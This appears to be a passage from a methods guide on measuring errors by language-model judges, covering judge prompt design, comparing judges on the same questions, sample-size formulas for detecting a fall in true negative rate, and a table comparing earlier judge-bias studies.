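The task must be hard enough that the judge regularly makes mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed only 3.5% of Mahmud's bugs, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 630 wrong answers per condition. Solve rates are a safer basis for choosing hard questions than judges' errors, because choosing questions that judges got wrong guarantees a high error rate for those judges. Mahmud's hard set, which is meant for testing future models, consists of 22 pairs that at least half the judges got wrong.

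The judge's prompt can change the result as much as the bias does. Three of Mahmud's judges gave their verdict before their reasons by default. Putting the reasons first raised their accuracy by an average of eight points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Telling them to trace the logic while still giving the verdict first did not help. In 15 responses from the full set of judges, the explanation contradicted the verdict above it. Elasky and colleagues found that a simpler judge prompt halved the measured benefit of debate in one pairing. The experimenter should ask for reasons first, write at least two prompts using separate problems, and report results for each prompt.

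All judges should be compared on the same questions. Suppose two identical judges each catch 60% of errors on 200 easier questions and 20% on 200 harder ones, for a TNR of 40%. If one judge's replies to half the harder questions are unreadable and the experimenter drops them, that judge's TNR rises to 47%. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by comparing formats only on questions that had valid results in every format. Zhou and colleagues compared proposers on shared sets of questions for a similar reason.

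### How many wrong answers

To detect a fall in TNR from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub> with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the fall if it is real), at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers per condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)]/(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

For a fall from 0.50 to 0.40, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 mistakes per condition. A proposer that is right 90% of the time must answer about 3,850 questions per condition to make that many. The formula assumes that the two conditions use different, independent answers.

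The experiment needs fewer answers if the judge sees the same ones in both conditions, because only answers whose verdict changes affect the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible.

| Fall in TNR | Answers in the two conditions | Wrong answers per condition | Questions if the proposer is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
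| 0.50 to 0.40 | Different | 385 | 3,850 |
| 0.50 to 0.40 | Same, 20% of verdicts change | 155 | 1,550 |
| 0.50 to 0.45 | Different | 1,562 | 15,620 |
| 0.50 to 0.45 | Same, 10% of verdicts change | 312 | 3,120 |

The 400 wrong programs per proposer are enough to detect a five-point effect of the source label, which is about the size Tang and Lin found for the older models, but too few to detect a two-point effect.

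The experimenter can find wrong answers faster by asking the proposer each question many times, as Zhou and colleagues did, but wrong answers to the same question are not independent. With four wrong answers per question and a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, the first row requires 2.5 times as many answers, or 963, from about 240 questions. Miller found that ignoring this grouping can make standard errors three times too small, in which case the experiment would need nine times as many answers as planned.

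With three proposers, four judges and six versions, some differences will look significant by chance. The experimenter should choose a few main comparisons in advance and correct for the number of tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this correction, paired tests and sample-size calculations.

The table compares this design with earlier ones.

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
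|---|---|---|
| Natural answers from 14 proposers, six of them with human labels, and 14 judges (Jain and colleagues) | Each judge's two error rates on the six labeled proposers | Leniency and lack of skill, with few wrong answers to separate them |
| 15 proposers crossed with 15 judges, source hidden (Zhou and colleagues) | The effects of question difficulty and proposer strength | Deference, convincing mistakes and faulty labels |
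| Same answer with and without arguments or a critic (Elasky and colleagues) | The effect of the added text | Persuasion, useful evidence and shared model family |
| Right and wrong designs for one specification (Mahmud) | The direction of errors at equal difficulty | Correctness and authorship |
| Same argument under two source labels (Tang and Lin) | The effect of the label | Bias and reasonable trust in a specialist |
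| Displayed source crossed with actual source (Chae and colleagues) | The label's effect, apart from quality | Bias and reasonable trust, since no answer is right or wrong |
| Judge's wrong answer replaced by another model's (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*) | Self-preference, apart from low skill | Familiar style and shared mistakes |
| Planted errors (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*) | Detection of known errors | Skill and readiness to raise objections, since it does not count false alarms |
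| Full design above | Leniency, persuasion, reputation and skill | Which features of an argument persuade, and whether results hold where no answer key exists |
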